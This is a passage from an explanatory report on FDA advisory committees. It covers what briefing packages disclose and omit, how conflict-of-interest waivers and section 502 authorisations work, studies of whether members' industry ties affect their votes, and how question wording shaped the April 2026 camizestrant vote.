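The document also describes a 76-year-old woman with heart disease who died on the second day of one trial. The investigator attributed her death to the vaccine because of the timing. FDA staff thought her heart disease was a more plausible cause but could not fully exclude a contribution from the vaccine. The case appears in the detailed safety section, but the summary table two pages earlier lists deaths as "Balanced; none assessed as related", so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the investigator's view.

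Readers interpreted the FDA's document differently. Alvarado reported that the agency's scientists were sceptical about the evidence of benefit. Fierce Biotech quoted Andrew Tsai, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, who found the document "balanced" and "not harsh". Moderna's shares rose as much as 10% that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Up After Favorable Read on Flu Shot in FDA Briefing Docs* (2026). Investors already knew the main result, so they were probably reacting to the FDA's opinion of it. Two days later, the committee voted 9–0 in favour of the vaccine for both age groups, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of the Benefit-Risk Profile* (2026).

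### How much journals and registries leave out

One vaccine is too small a sample to establish how often a briefing package would add important information. Two studies have measured gaps between confidential or regulatory documents and the published record, but neither examined briefing packages.

In *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's medical and statistical reviews from the approval packages of 33 new drugs that the agency approved in 2001 and 2002. The reviews covered 164 trials of effectiveness. About five years after approval, researchers had published 128 of the trials (78%). Trials with favourable main outcomes had nearly five times the odds of publication, although the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 17).

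The FDA's reviews of the published trials included 43 main outcomes that did not favour the new drug, and the journal articles omitted 20 of them. Rising and colleagues also compared the FDA reviewers' overall conclusions with those in the articles. Nine of the 99 conclusions differed, and all nine were more favourable to the drug in the journal version.

In *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2013), Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues started from the full clinical study reports of 101 trials, which they had obtained from manufacturers. Most of them work at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the public health system. They checked whether each source gave enough numbers on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects, for another researcher to combine the results with those of other trials.

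| Type of outcome | Outcomes | Complete in clinical study reports | Complete in journals or registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,080 | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 92 | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 215 | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 30 | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 101 | 88% | 51% |
| Adverse events of special interest | 321 | 84% | 27% |

Adverse events of special interest are the side effects that researchers watch for most closely in a given disease or treatment, such as suicidal behaviour in trials of antidepressants. They had one of the widest gaps in the table, and a committee is likely to ask about them. Part of the overall gap came from 15 trials with no journal article or registry report.

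The briefing package falls between the sources in these two studies. It is a summary, so it cannot close the whole gap that Wieseler and colleagues found, and it probably omits some of the outcomes that Rising and colleagues took from the FDA's longer reviews. But FDA staff have a reason to include unfavourable results, since those are often why they want advice. A package can also be quite complete for the outcomes it covers. The flu vaccine tables, for example, give the number of cases and the size of each group, the kind of detail that Wieseler and colleagues required.

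Neither study gives a firm estimate of the gap today. Rising and colleagues included only approved drugs and left out any that had since come off the market, and the gap may be wider for drugs that failed. Manufacturers chose whether to give IQWiG their reports, and 40 of the 101 trials concerned depression. Most trials in both samples predate the registration requirements that journals introduced in 2005 and US law in 2007. Those rules should have narrowed the gap, although Wieseler and colleagues thought they were not being applied well enough.

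The public can also learn of a safety problem through a committee, as it did with the painkiller rofecoxib, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

### What the packages leave out

Without the full patient data, outsiders have to trust the summaries in a briefing package, and sometimes a result is not even summarized. FDA staff wrote that the flu vaccine's efficacy against each strain was similar in younger and older participants, but added "data not shown". Moderna's document charted those results, but if the FDA had published only its own document, readers could not have checked the statement.

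A more important limit is that the agency chooses which issues to include. In the disclaimer at the front of its flu document, the FDA warned that the package might not cover everything relevant to its decision, and that issues the committee never discussed could affect the outcome. A reader who finds no mention of a problem therefore cannot conclude that there is none. The staff may have left out a problem because they had already resolved it, considered it unsuitable for a committee, or had not finished studying it.

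The FDA may also disclose little about its own conduct in a briefing document. Earlier in 2026, it had refused to review Moderna's application, then reversed its decision within days. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that Moderna felt blindsided and thought the refusal contradicted the agency's previous guidance. In the executive summary of its briefing document, the FDA gave only the dates on which it received the application and accepted it for review.

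Disagreements inside the agency can be hard to see too. The cover of the flu document names an FDA division but no individual reviewers. Raval and Brennan (2026) are named on the meeting slides, *FDA Review of Efficacy, Immunogenicity, and Safety of mFlusiva (mRNA-1010)*, but the briefing document presents a single assessment of each safety issue. An approval package usually contains separate reviews by physicians, statisticians and other specialists, which makes it easier to tell whether they agreed.

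Finally, there is a briefing package only if the FDA calls a committee, and it decides on many products without one.

### Complete response letters

Since 2025, the FDA has also published complete response letters, including some for products it has not approved. These letters fill part of the gap in public disclosure for products that never go to a committee. Before then, the public often had to rely on the company's explanation of why the agency had not approved its product.

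For some purposes, a letter is better evidence than a briefing package because it gives the agency's reasons for a decision rather than its staff's preliminary views. It can also cover problems that the FDA would rarely take to a committee, such as a failed factory inspection, although the agency may redact the details.

But a letter comes too late for outsiders to influence the decision. It also discloses much less. The FDA writes it to a company that already has all the data, so the agency can mention a trial's shortcomings without describing the trial or reporting its other results. No matching document from the sponsor accompanies the letter, so a company that thinks the FDA has misread its evidence has to say so elsewhere. The letters also cover only refusals, so they don't show what doubts the staff had about a product that the agency approved on the first attempt.

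The two documents are most useful together. When the FDA refuses a product that a committee has considered, readers can compare the reasons in the letter with the concerns in the briefing package. If the main reason for the refusal was missing from the package, the committee may have spent its meeting on the wrong question.

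## Who sits on a committee and how conflicts of interest are handled

Most committee members are physicians or other scientists whom the FDA chose for their expertise, and a few represent consumers, patients and industry. Everyone votes except the industry representative. Many experts in a disease also work with companies that develop drugs for it, so the FDA has to decide which of those ties should keep someone off a committee.

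### Who votes

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues counted who cast the 476 votes at 34 meetings of the gastrointestinal drugs committee between 1998 and 2018 (*Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, 2021).

| Seat | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary member or expert consultant | 222 | 46.6% |
| Standing member | 106 | 22.3% |
| Member of another FDA committee | 57 | 12.0% |
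| Chair | 34 | 7.1% |
| Consumer representative | 28 | 5.9% |
| Patient representative | 27 | 5.7% |
| Federal employee | 2 | 0.4% |

Standing members serve for a term, while temporary voting members join for one meeting, usually to supply a specialty the standing members lack. In this sample, temporary members cast more than twice as many votes as ordinary standing members. The FDA can pick temporary members after it knows which product the committee will discuss, so it has considerable influence over who votes on each product.

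A committee can struggle without temporary members who know the diseases under discussion. In May 2025, the cancer drugs committee met to discuss four applications while a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting such members. An unnamed agency insider called the result "absolute chaos", according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

The law requires a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. In 1991, the FDA began adding a patient representative, who speaks for people with the disease and their caregivers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 233 of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 had a patient representative and 224 had a consumer representative. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern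 California, said in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* that patient members can explain what it is like to live with a condition, but generally do not go through the same screening for scientific expertise as other members.

The industry representative speaks for drug or device companies in general, while the sponsor sends its own team to present its case. Kanter said an industry representative can point out practical constraints, such as supply or manufacturing problems, that the sponsor usually cannot raise unless a member asks. Federal conflict-of-interest laws do not apply to these representatives, because the FDA appoints them to give the industry's point of view.

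### The 2025 limit on company employees

On 17 April 2025, Martin Makary, the newly confirmed head of the FDA, announced a directive to restrict employees of companies the agency regulates from serving as official committee members, "where statutorily allowed". A company employee can still serve if a statute requires an industry seat or, in rare cases, if nobody else has the necessary expertise.

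The first exception may cover most industry seats. The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 requires an industry representative on each panel, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*. Kanter described a narrower reading, in which the requirement covers only committees created after the Act. She guessed that the FDA might remove industry representatives from older committees, including those for cancer drugs and vaccines. A week after the announcement, Serebrov (2025) reported in *Clarification* that the directive might have little effect on the makeup of the drug and device committees.

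The FDA did not name any committee that would lose its industry representative, so it is hard to tell what the directive has changed in practice. Industry representatives had no vote, so removing them could not have changed many votes. The directive also does not apply to a university professor who consults for a drug company. Kanter told BioSpace that the industry ties of scientific members were the central problem and that the FDA had not yet addressed them directly.

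### Financial interests and waivers

Most outside members are "special government employees", so they are subject to a criminal statute, 18 USC 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It prohibits government employees from taking part "personally and substantially", including by giving advice, in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest.

The statute counts the member's own interests and those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, a prospective employer, and any organisation the member works for or helps to run. A professor can therefore have a conflict because a company pays her university, even if she receives none of the money.

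The Office of Government Ethics, which sets ethics rules for the executive branch, can exempt interests that are too remote or small to matter. An agency can also grant a waiver. For a regular government employee, the official who made the appointment must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the employee's work. For an outside adviser, the official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, so even a large interest can be acceptable if the FDA's need for the expert is great enough.

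Congress has tightened and then relaxed the conditions for waivers.

| Period | Test for an outside adviser | Limit on the number of waivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1997 | Need outweighs the potential conflict | None |
| 1997 to 2007 | The same, and on new-drug panels the waiver must also be necessary to provide "essential expertise" | None |
| October 2007 to September 2012 | The same, with the "essential expertise" test extended to all FDA committees | 95% of the 2007 rate in the first year, falling to 75% in the fifth |
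| Since October 2012 | Need outweighs the potential conflict | None |

The 2007 text, reproduced by the government's publishing office (GPO), capped the share of places at meetings that could go to members with waivers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that 200 members, about 16% of the participants at 83 meetings, had at least one conflict determination. If the 2007 rate had also been 16%, the FDA could have granted waivers for no more than 12% of places by 2012.

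The FDA (2008) set stricter conflict-of-interest rules in its guidance than Congress required. A member whose disqualifying interests, combined with those of a spouse and minor children, exceeded $50,000 would generally not take part, regardless of how much the committee needed their expertise. For smaller interests, the agency recommended that staff in most cases document their search for an equally qualified expert with fewer conflicts.

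In 2012, Congress removed the caps and the "essential expertise" test and put more emphasis on recruitment. Under the current U.S. Code, the FDA must ask for referrals at least every 180 days from universities, professional societies, patient groups and "product developers", among others. Companies can therefore suggest candidates for the committees that review their products, although the FDA still screens those candidates.

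The $50,000 limit was the FDA's own policy, so the 2012 change did not automatically end it. The agency's 2014 form for disclosing waived interests has no category above $50,000 for a member's personal and family interests. However, the FDA's current list of committee guidance omits the 2008 conflict guidance, so it is unclear how strictly the agency still applies the limit.

### Appearances

A member can comply with the criminal statute and still appear biased. Under section 502 of the government's ethics regulations, the FDA considers whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the member's impartiality. *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016) explains the FDA's approach. The FDA still marks that guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", but the regulation is binding.

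Section 502 covers more relationships than the criminal statute. A member may appear to have a conflict of interest if she consulted for the sponsor within the past 12 months, advises it on an unrelated product, has an adult child who works there, or helps run a charity it funds. Older ties can also count if they were long and lucrative or involved the product under review.

The FDA can authorise such a member to take part if the government's interest in her participation outweighs the concern about appearances. The regulation lists six factors for this decision:

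- the nature of the relationship
- the effect on the finances of the person in that relationship
- the importance of the member's role
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the difficulty of finding another expert
- any change to the member's duties that would reduce the concern

The last factor lets the FDA compromise by allowing an expert to join the discussion without voting, or only to give a presentation and answer questions about it.

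### What the FDA publishes about members' interests

The FDA must post each financial waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, unless it learned of the conflict less than 30 days before the meeting. In *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014), the FDA commits to publishing the type of interest and its dollar range, the company involved, whether that company is the sponsor or a competitor, and the reasons for the waiver. A member who does not agree to this disclosure cannot take part. For example, the FDA posted waivers in this way for a June 2017 meeting on childhood cancer drugs.

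The FDA issues Section 502 authorisations at 27% of meetings but has never posted one publicly, as Kanter and Mankowitz point out.

### An oncologist with two clients

Suppose Company A has applied for approval of a breast cancer drug, and the FDA wants a particular oncologist as a temporary voting member. She earns $8,000 a year advising Company A on a leukaemia drug, and $20,000 a year advising Company B on a breast cancer drug that would compete with Company A's. The table applies the 2008 guidance and the 2016 draft to this case.

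| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Does the meeting focus on the interests of identifiable companies? | Yes, it concerns one company's application |
| Will it directly and predictably affect any company's finances? | Yes, both Company A's and Company B's, because the drugs compete closely |
| What must she report? | Both contracts, on a confidential form (Form FDA 3410) |
| Is her work for Company B a disqualifying interest? | Probably, because approval of a rival drug could affect the product she advises on |
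| Is her work for Company A a disqualifying interest? | Perhaps not, because the leukaemia drug is not before the committee |
| Do her disqualifying interests exceed $50,000? | No, they come to $20,000 |
| Can the FDA grant a waiver for Company B? | Yes, if its need for her outweighs the potential conflict |
| Does her work for Company A create an appearance problem? | Yes, because Company A is the sponsor and she currently works for it |
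| Can the FDA authorise her to take part anyway? | Yes, and it counts in her favour that the contract is small and concerns another product |

The FDA could let her vote, limit her to the discussion or look for someone else. If it let her vote, it would post a waiver showing consulting work for a competitor worth between $10,001 and $25,000. It would not post the authorisation for her work for Company A, so the public would not learn from the FDA's postings that she had also advised the sponsor. A reporter might find the Company A contract in Open Payments, the federal database of company payments to doctors, but would have to think to look there.

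If she were advising Company A on the breast cancer drug itself, that contract would probably require a waiver too, and the FDA would have to publish the waiver. If her leukaemia work had ended eight months before the meeting, it would still raise an appearance problem, but if it had ended 18 months before, it generally would not. If she had helped run a trial that the committee was about to review, the FDA would apply its general principle that members should not review their own work.

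### Do members with ties vote differently?

Pham-Kanter (2014), an earlier study by Genevieve Kanter, covered 1,379 members of drug committees who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare members who had different kinds of ties against members who had none.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value |
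|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Sponsor only, through a seat on its advisory board | 4.97 | 0.005 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that members with the tie favoured the sponsor more often than members without it. For example, if 60% of members without ties voted for the sponsor, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that 69% of members with the tie did, and an odds ratio of 4.97 would mean that 88% did.

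Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties to a sponsor are associated with a bias in its favour and that ties to several companies are not. Her evidence is stronger for the first conclusion than for the second. Judging by the p-values, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance, so it would be risky to assume that our oncologist's work for Company B cancels out her work for Company A. The result for advisory boards is much larger, but it does not prove that board membership changes anyone's vote, because a company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its products.

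*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, explained votes better than financial ties did.

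Khan and colleagues found no association in the gastrointestinal committee. The odds ratio for members with a conflict involving the sponsor was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 2.39).

Khan and colleagues' study is too small to contradict Pham-Kanter's. It had only 33 votes from members with sponsor conflicts, and its confidence interval includes her estimate of 1.49. All 33 votes were cast before 2006, so the study also cannot show how sponsor ties affect votes under the current rules.

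The measured effect of conflicts on votes also depends on how a study defines a conflict. A tie to the sponsor gives a member a reason to favour the drug, while a tie to a competitor gives a reason to oppose it, so a study that counts both together may find little effect even if each influences votes. A broad definition is also likely to include more of the leading specialists, because companies want their advice. If these specialists are harder to persuade, members with more ties could vote against more drugs because of their expertise rather than their financial interests.

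The 2019 study gives some support to this explanation. After Congress passed a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. The law was intended to reduce companies' influence, but it may have helped them win votes. Other things may have changed at the same time, including the quality of the applications, so the law may not account for the whole increase.

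A systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (*Value in Health*, 2026), found 18 studies of committee activity between 1997 and 2022. The evidence linking members' conflicts to their votes was mixed. Several studies suggested that conflicts had become less common after the 2007 law. Khan and colleagues found that the share of votes in the gastrointestinal committee from members with a conflict fell from about a third before 2006 to between 6% and 10% afterwards, but their time periods are too broad to show whether the fall began before the law took effect.

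The review's estimates of how common conflicts are range from 15% to over 70% of meetings, partly because the studies covered different committees and years. Counting votes instead of meetings can make a similar difference. In Khan and colleagues' data, 71% of meetings had at least one voting member with a conflict, but such members cast only 15.5% of votes.

### Patient and consumer representatives

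Patient and consumer representatives seldom have direct financial ties to companies, but many help run advocacy groups that do. Kanter and Mankowitz identified the groups in which 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives were active, then searched the groups' annual reports and websites for donations from drug companies in the year of each meeting.

| Share of 234 meetings with at least one representative from a group funded by | Patient representative | Consumer representative | Either |
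|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug company | 25.8% | 17.4% | 38.0% |
| The sponsor of the drug under review | About 7% | About 5% | 10.7% |

Consumer representatives from industry-funded groups attended 88.9% of the nervous system drugs committee's meetings, while five of the 12 committees had no such representatives. Only 39 consumer representatives served on the 12 committees over ten years, so one person who attends repeatedly can account for much of a committee's total.

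The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug company funding in any year for which they could not find its donors. An earlier study attributed conflicts to patient groups in only 9% of representatives' appearances from 2009 to 2012, but it counted fewer kinds of organisations and roles.

The FDA may have known about these ties and authorised them under section 502, which covers people who are active in a group that the sponsor funds. Outsiders cannot check, because the FDA does not post the authorisations. It may also have missed some of the ties. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the part of the disclosure form on appearances is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. The instructions do not explicitly mention ties through organisations.

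Kanter and Mankowitz did not study whether these ties influenced votes. A representative from a group with a hundred donors may feel no loyalty to any of them, and the group may be where the most knowledgeable patients are. But in an earlier survey, 12% of patient organisations received more than half their money from industry, and such a group would have more to lose by opposing its donors. In the gastrointestinal sample, patient and consumer representatives together cast about 12% of the votes, enough to decide a close vote. The FDA's 2025 plan to give patients and caregivers a larger role on committees makes these indirect ties more important.

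### Public speakers

Speakers at the open public hearing don't have to pass a conflict check, and they heavily favour approval. Leah Rand, who co-wrote the *Value in Health* review, and her colleagues analysed transcripts from 2015 to 2023 of meetings with a vote on a new drug or a new use for a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Members of the public gave 1,481 testimonies at 155 of the 161 meetings, according to HealthDay (2025).

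Of these testimonies, 82% supported approval, 11% opposed it and 7% were neutral. Patients and their families were the largest group of speakers, and 99% of those who had taken the drug, or had a relative who had, supported approval. Public health advocates from organisations that do not represent a particular disease were the only group in which most speakers (72%) opposed it.

About 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and they were 11% more likely than the others to recommend approval. Gentilini and colleagues found a larger effect in earlier studies, where speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Part of the difference arises because one result compares percentages and the other compares odds. When most people support approval anyway, a modest increase in the percentage produces a larger change in the odds. But Rand's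 11% figure corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 2, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole difference.

Financial ties probably appear to matter more among speakers than among members because of how each group is selected. The FDA screens members and excludes some of those with the strongest ties. Speakers volunteer, and a patient who improved on a drug is more likely to do so than one who stopped taking it. The patient who improved may also be more willing to accept the sponsor's help with travel. Payment would then be associated with praise even if it didn't change what the patient said. Either way, members hear an unrepresentative set of experiences.

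### Expertise and trust

People who favour strict rules argue that the committees exist partly to reassure the public, and that a member who works for the sponsor undermines this purpose even if the work does not affect her vote. Disclosure alone does not solve the problem, because readers learn that a member has a conflict but not how much to discount her opinion.

The argument for leniency is strongest in small fields, where only a handful of people may understand the disease and most of them have worked with the few companies that study it. The FDA acknowledges in its 2016 draft that the pool of qualified experts "may be very limited" and that scheduling problems can shrink it further. If the agency excludes these people, it may have to leave seats empty or fill them with members who know less about the disease. The fall in expertise reported in the 2019 study suggests that this happens.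 The May 2025 cancer meeting also shows what can happen when specialists are missing, although they were missing because of a hiring freeze.

Committee seats can stay empty because of conflict rules, but also because experts are too busy to serve or the FDA is slow to recruit. The U.S. Code requires the agency to report to Congress each year how many seats are vacant and how many of the people it contacted could not serve because of a disqualifying financial interest. Those figures would be better evidence of the rules' effect than the general claims each side tends to make.

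The studies of voting support a narrower rule than excluding everyone with a tie. The clearest warning sign is an exclusive relationship with the sponsor, especially a seat on its advisory board, so the FDA has good reason to refuse those members a vote while still letting them join the discussion or answer questions. The FDA could also post section 502 authorisations, as Kanter and Mankowitz recommend, without the committees losing much expertise, since the members concerned could still take part. A few experts might decline because of the publicity, but members who need financial waivers already have to accept it.

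### Conflicts over ideas

An expert can also have a stake in a scientific position. A cardiologist who has published several papers arguing that a drug causes heart attacks may find it hard to accept new evidence that it is safe. A researcher who has spent years developing the theory behind a treatment may also struggle to accept that the treatment failed.

In *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues*, Public Citizen and seven other groups objected that the agency routinely considered "intellectual bias" when it screened members and had inappropriately excluded people because of it. The 2016 draft does not contain that phrase. The nearest provision is the rule's catch-all for other circumstances that might raise doubts about a member's impartiality. The FDA's examples include past involvement with the product or in a lawsuit against the sponsor.

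It can be reasonable to exclude someone who has publicly committed to an answer before seeing the evidence. But experts are supposed to form opinions about drugs in their field, and a committee without such people would give poor advice. Opinions have no threshold like the $50,000 limit on financial interests, so the FDA has to judge when a view has become a bias. If it excluded a drug's critics for bias more often than its supporters, it could make the committee more favourable to the drug even if no member had a financial conflict.

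Outsiders have almost no way to check whether the FDA excludes experts for their published opinions. The agency's yearly report to Congress gives one figure for people who could not serve because of a financial interest and another for people who did not take part for any other reason. The second figure would include both experts excluded for their opinions and experts who were on holiday.

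## How the public meeting and the vote work

On 30 April 2026, the cancer drugs committee reviewed two AstraZeneca drugs, camizestrant in the morning and Truqap in the afternoon. The members voted 6 to 3 that the company had not shown a meaningful benefit from camizestrant, then 7 to 1, with one abstention, in favour of a new use for Truqap. About 1,850 people attended, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

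### The order of proceedings

The times below come from FDA's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for the camizestrant session, which ended four minutes early.

| Scheduled start | Part of the meeting |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Opening and introductions |
| 8:05 | Conflict of interest statement |
| 8:10 | FDA's opening remarks |
| 8:25 | Open public hearing |
| 8:55 | AstraZeneca's presentation |
| 9:40 | FDA's presentation |
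| 10:25 | Break |
| 10:35 | Members' questions to both sides |
| 11:00 | Discussion, vote and explanations of votes |

Neil Vasan, the acting chair, began by asking members not to discuss the drug during breaks, according to the transcript, FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2026). An FDA officer then read the conflict-of-interest statement. The agency had screened the members' financial interests and issued no waivers. The statement did not mention section 502 authorisations, so listeners could not tell whether any member had needed one.

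The officer also explained that Tara Frenkl of Bayer was there as the industry representative because the FDA had concluded that the law required one at this meeting. Since the 2025 directive, the agency has included industry representatives only where a statute requires them. The cancer committee therefore kept its industry seat, which Kanter had guessed it might lose under the directive.

Mirat Shah, an FDA oncologist, set out the agency's objections and read the voting question before AstraZeneca presented. The FDA also gave the last presentation before the members' questions. The company and the agency each had 45 minutes for their main presentations, but the FDA had another 15 for opening remarks.

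Seven presentations from the public came after Shah's remarks and before AstraZeneca's case, so the speakers had to rely on the briefing document, which had been public for two days. Ming-Hei Tai, a hospital pharmacist with no ties to the company, used his four minutes to distinguish prognostic biomarkers, which show that a patient is likely to do worse, from predictive ones, which show that a particular treatment will help. He argued that AstraZeneca had not shown its marker was predictive, and that approval would open "Pandora's box" for other trials.

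Two members later relied on the same distinction, and a third rejected the "Pandora's box" warning when he explained his vote. The members may have thought of the distinction themselves, but Tai's presentation suggests that a well-prepared outsider can contribute to the debate.

During the discussion, the company could speak only with the chair's permission. When a member raised the flashes of light that some patients saw while taking camizestrant, AstraZeneca asked to respond to that and to an earlier point. Vasan let the company respond only about the flashes.

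The FDA had supplied no discussion questions, so Vasan chose three topics: the evidence as a whole, the ideal trial, and how doctors would use the drug in practice. The members barely reached the third. Their discussion before the vote takes up about 24 of the transcript's 196 pages, so it probably lasted about half an hour.

### How the question steered the camizestrant debate

Patients with this form of breast cancer usually start on an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers estrogen, and a CDK4/6 inhibitor, which slows cell division. They change treatment when scans show the cancer growing. In AstraZeneca's SERENA-6 trial, doctors tested patients' blood, in some cases every two to three months, for ESR1 mutations, which make tumours resistant to aromatase inhibitors. Patients who had a mutation but no sign that their cancer was growing were randomly assigned to replace the aromatase inhibitor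 with camizestrant or to stay on their existing treatment.

The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. The rate of growth or death was 56% lower with camizestrant (hazard ratio 0.44), and the median time was 6.8 months longer.

The FDA accepted that result but questioned what it meant for patients. An early switch may delay the next sign of growth without helping patients live longer, and it may cut short the benefit of the first treatment. A trial testing this would have to compare switching when the mutation is detected with switching when the cancer progresses. SERENA-6 did not allow patients in the comparison group to receive camizestrant after their cancer grew. Michael Kelley, an oncologist on the committee, said that the members needed to know how early treatment with the drug compared with later treatment, but that the trial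 had in effect compared early treatment with never giving the drug.

Kelley slightly overstated the point, because 14% of the comparison group later received another drug of the same class, according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal*. AstraZeneca argued that waiting was harmful because tumours acquire more genetic changes and become harder to treat. Vasan added that no oral drug of this type had been approved when the trial began in 2021, so requiring one as the next treatment would have committed patients to an experimental therapy.

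FDA's *Draft Questions* (2026) asked the committee whether the trial had "demonstrated" a "clinically meaningful benefit" in patients whose mutation appeared "prior to radiographic progression", meaning before scans showed tumor growth. The word "demonstrated" put the burden of proof on AstraZeneca. The FDA did not define "clinically meaningful", so members had to decide whether a delay in tumor growth was enough. The phrase "prior to radiographic progression" made the timing of the treatment switch part of the question.

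Frenkl objected to this emphasis on timing. She said the company had designed the trial, with the FDA's agreement, to test whether switching when the mutation appeared had a clinical benefit, and that whether to switch early or late was a different question. Vasan agreed that the vote was about this drug in this setting. Laleh Amiri-Kordestani, the head of the FDA division reviewing the drug, replied that although the agency was not asking about a strategy, approving the drug would also mean accepting the strategy, because the mutation test was part of the proposed use.

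Her answer left members free to choose their own comparison. Camizestrant clearly delayed tumor growth compared with staying on the old treatment, but the trial could not show whether switching early was better than waiting for growth and then switching. Much of the disagreement in the vote seems to come from this choice. Serebrov (2026), in *Unique trial strategy muddies the ODAC waters for camizestrant*, reported that the discussion focused more on the trial strategy than on the drug.

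The FDA could have asked separately whether the delay in growth was meaningful and whether the evidence justified switching before scans showed growth. Members could then have voted yes on the first question and no on the second.

### What members said about survival

Overall survival, the time until death from any cause, was the other main subject of the debate. The final results were not due until 2028, and Shah warned that the trial might be too small to show a statistically significant difference even then.

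| Voting member | Seat and field | Vote | View of the survival data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toni Choueiri | Standing, urological cancers | Yes | No sign of harm |
| Neil Vasan | Standing, breast cancer | Yes | Leaned in the drug's favour |
| William Gradishar | Standing, breast cancer | Yes | Uninterpretable, perhaps permanently |
| Natalie Compagni-Portis | Temporary, patient representative | No | No evidence of longer life |
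| Stanley Lipkowitz | Temporary, breast cancer | No | A benefit would have won his vote |
| Sarah Colonna | Temporary, breast cancer | No | Did not mention it in her explanation |
| Michael Kelley | Temporary, general oncology | No | Even final results would not settle the question |
| Lori Dodd | Temporary, statistics | No | Design could not show a long-term benefit |
| Karla Ballman | Temporary, statistics | No | A larger difference would have won her vote |

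Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology official who attended, told BioSpace reporter McKenzie that the panel at times became "really fixated" on survival, even though both sides had made clear that the trial was not designed to detect a survival difference. The complaint is fair given the trial's size, but Shah had already told the members that a survival gain "could overcome some of the uncertainties" here, although the FDA does not typically require one for this cancer.

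Kelley's objection is harder to answer. If the comparison group never received camizestrant, a survival gain could come from getting the drug at all rather than from getting it early. Lipkowitz and Ballman were therefore willing to accept evidence that would not have answered their own question about timing. Their position is still reasonable, because longer survival than with existing care would be a benefit in itself.

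All three standing members voted yes and all six temporary members voted no. If the type of seat had no bearing on the votes, the chance that all three yes votes would come from standing members would be 1 in 84. But this was only one meeting, and the members also came from different fields. The four breast cancer specialists split evenly, while both statisticians and the patient representative voted no. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the FDA chose the temporary members for their views, but the result shows how much that choice can matter.

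### Truqap and the problem of "yes"

In the afternoon, the FDA asked whether the benefit of adding Truqap to two other drugs outweighed the risk in a form of metastatic prostate cancer. The trial had again found a delay in cancer growth on scans. Most members thought the delay could be meaningful for some patients and the side effects manageable. The member who voted no thought the benefit was modest compared with the side effects. The member who abstained was torn between the positive result and concerns about safety monitoring in ordinary practice.

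The FDA did not ask about risk in the camizestrant question, although a patient in an earlier trial had a life-threatening heart rhythm while taking camizestrant with ribociclib, a CDK4/6 inhibitor. A question about benefit and risk would probably not have reversed the vote, because Colonna and Kelley voted no even though they said safety did not particularly concern them. Comparing the two results also does not isolate the effect of wording, because the trials were different and only four of the nine voters took part in both sessions.

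Wording can also change what a "yes" means. If the FDA had asked whether to defer its decision on camizestrant until the survival results in 2028, a yes would have counted against immediate approval. Lipkowitz and Ballman might have voted yes, but neither answer would have fit Kelley's view, because he wanted a different trial rather than more time. If the FDA had asked whether approval should not be delayed, a member who wanted to wait would have had to vote no on a negatively worded question.

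A headline that gives only the vote count can mislead readers. A 6 to 3 vote for deferral would look like support for the drug to someone who did not know the question. Researchers who compare votes with FDA decisions also have to recode such questions before counting a vote as favourable.

### Why members vote at the same time

Until 2007, members generally voted in turn. When the FDA proposed simultaneous voting, Wood wrote on the blog The Pump Handle that each member commented and voted after hearing the previous votes. The FDA published draft guidance on the change in November 2007, following recommendations from the Institute of Medicine and pressure from Congress, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007).

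The concern was herding, in which people follow earlier voters instead of their own judgement. If the first four members vote yes, the fifth may put aside her doubts because she assumes they noticed something she missed. Her vote then adds no new information, but it makes the majority look stronger to the sixth.

In its final guidance of August 2008, the FDA recommended several safeguards:

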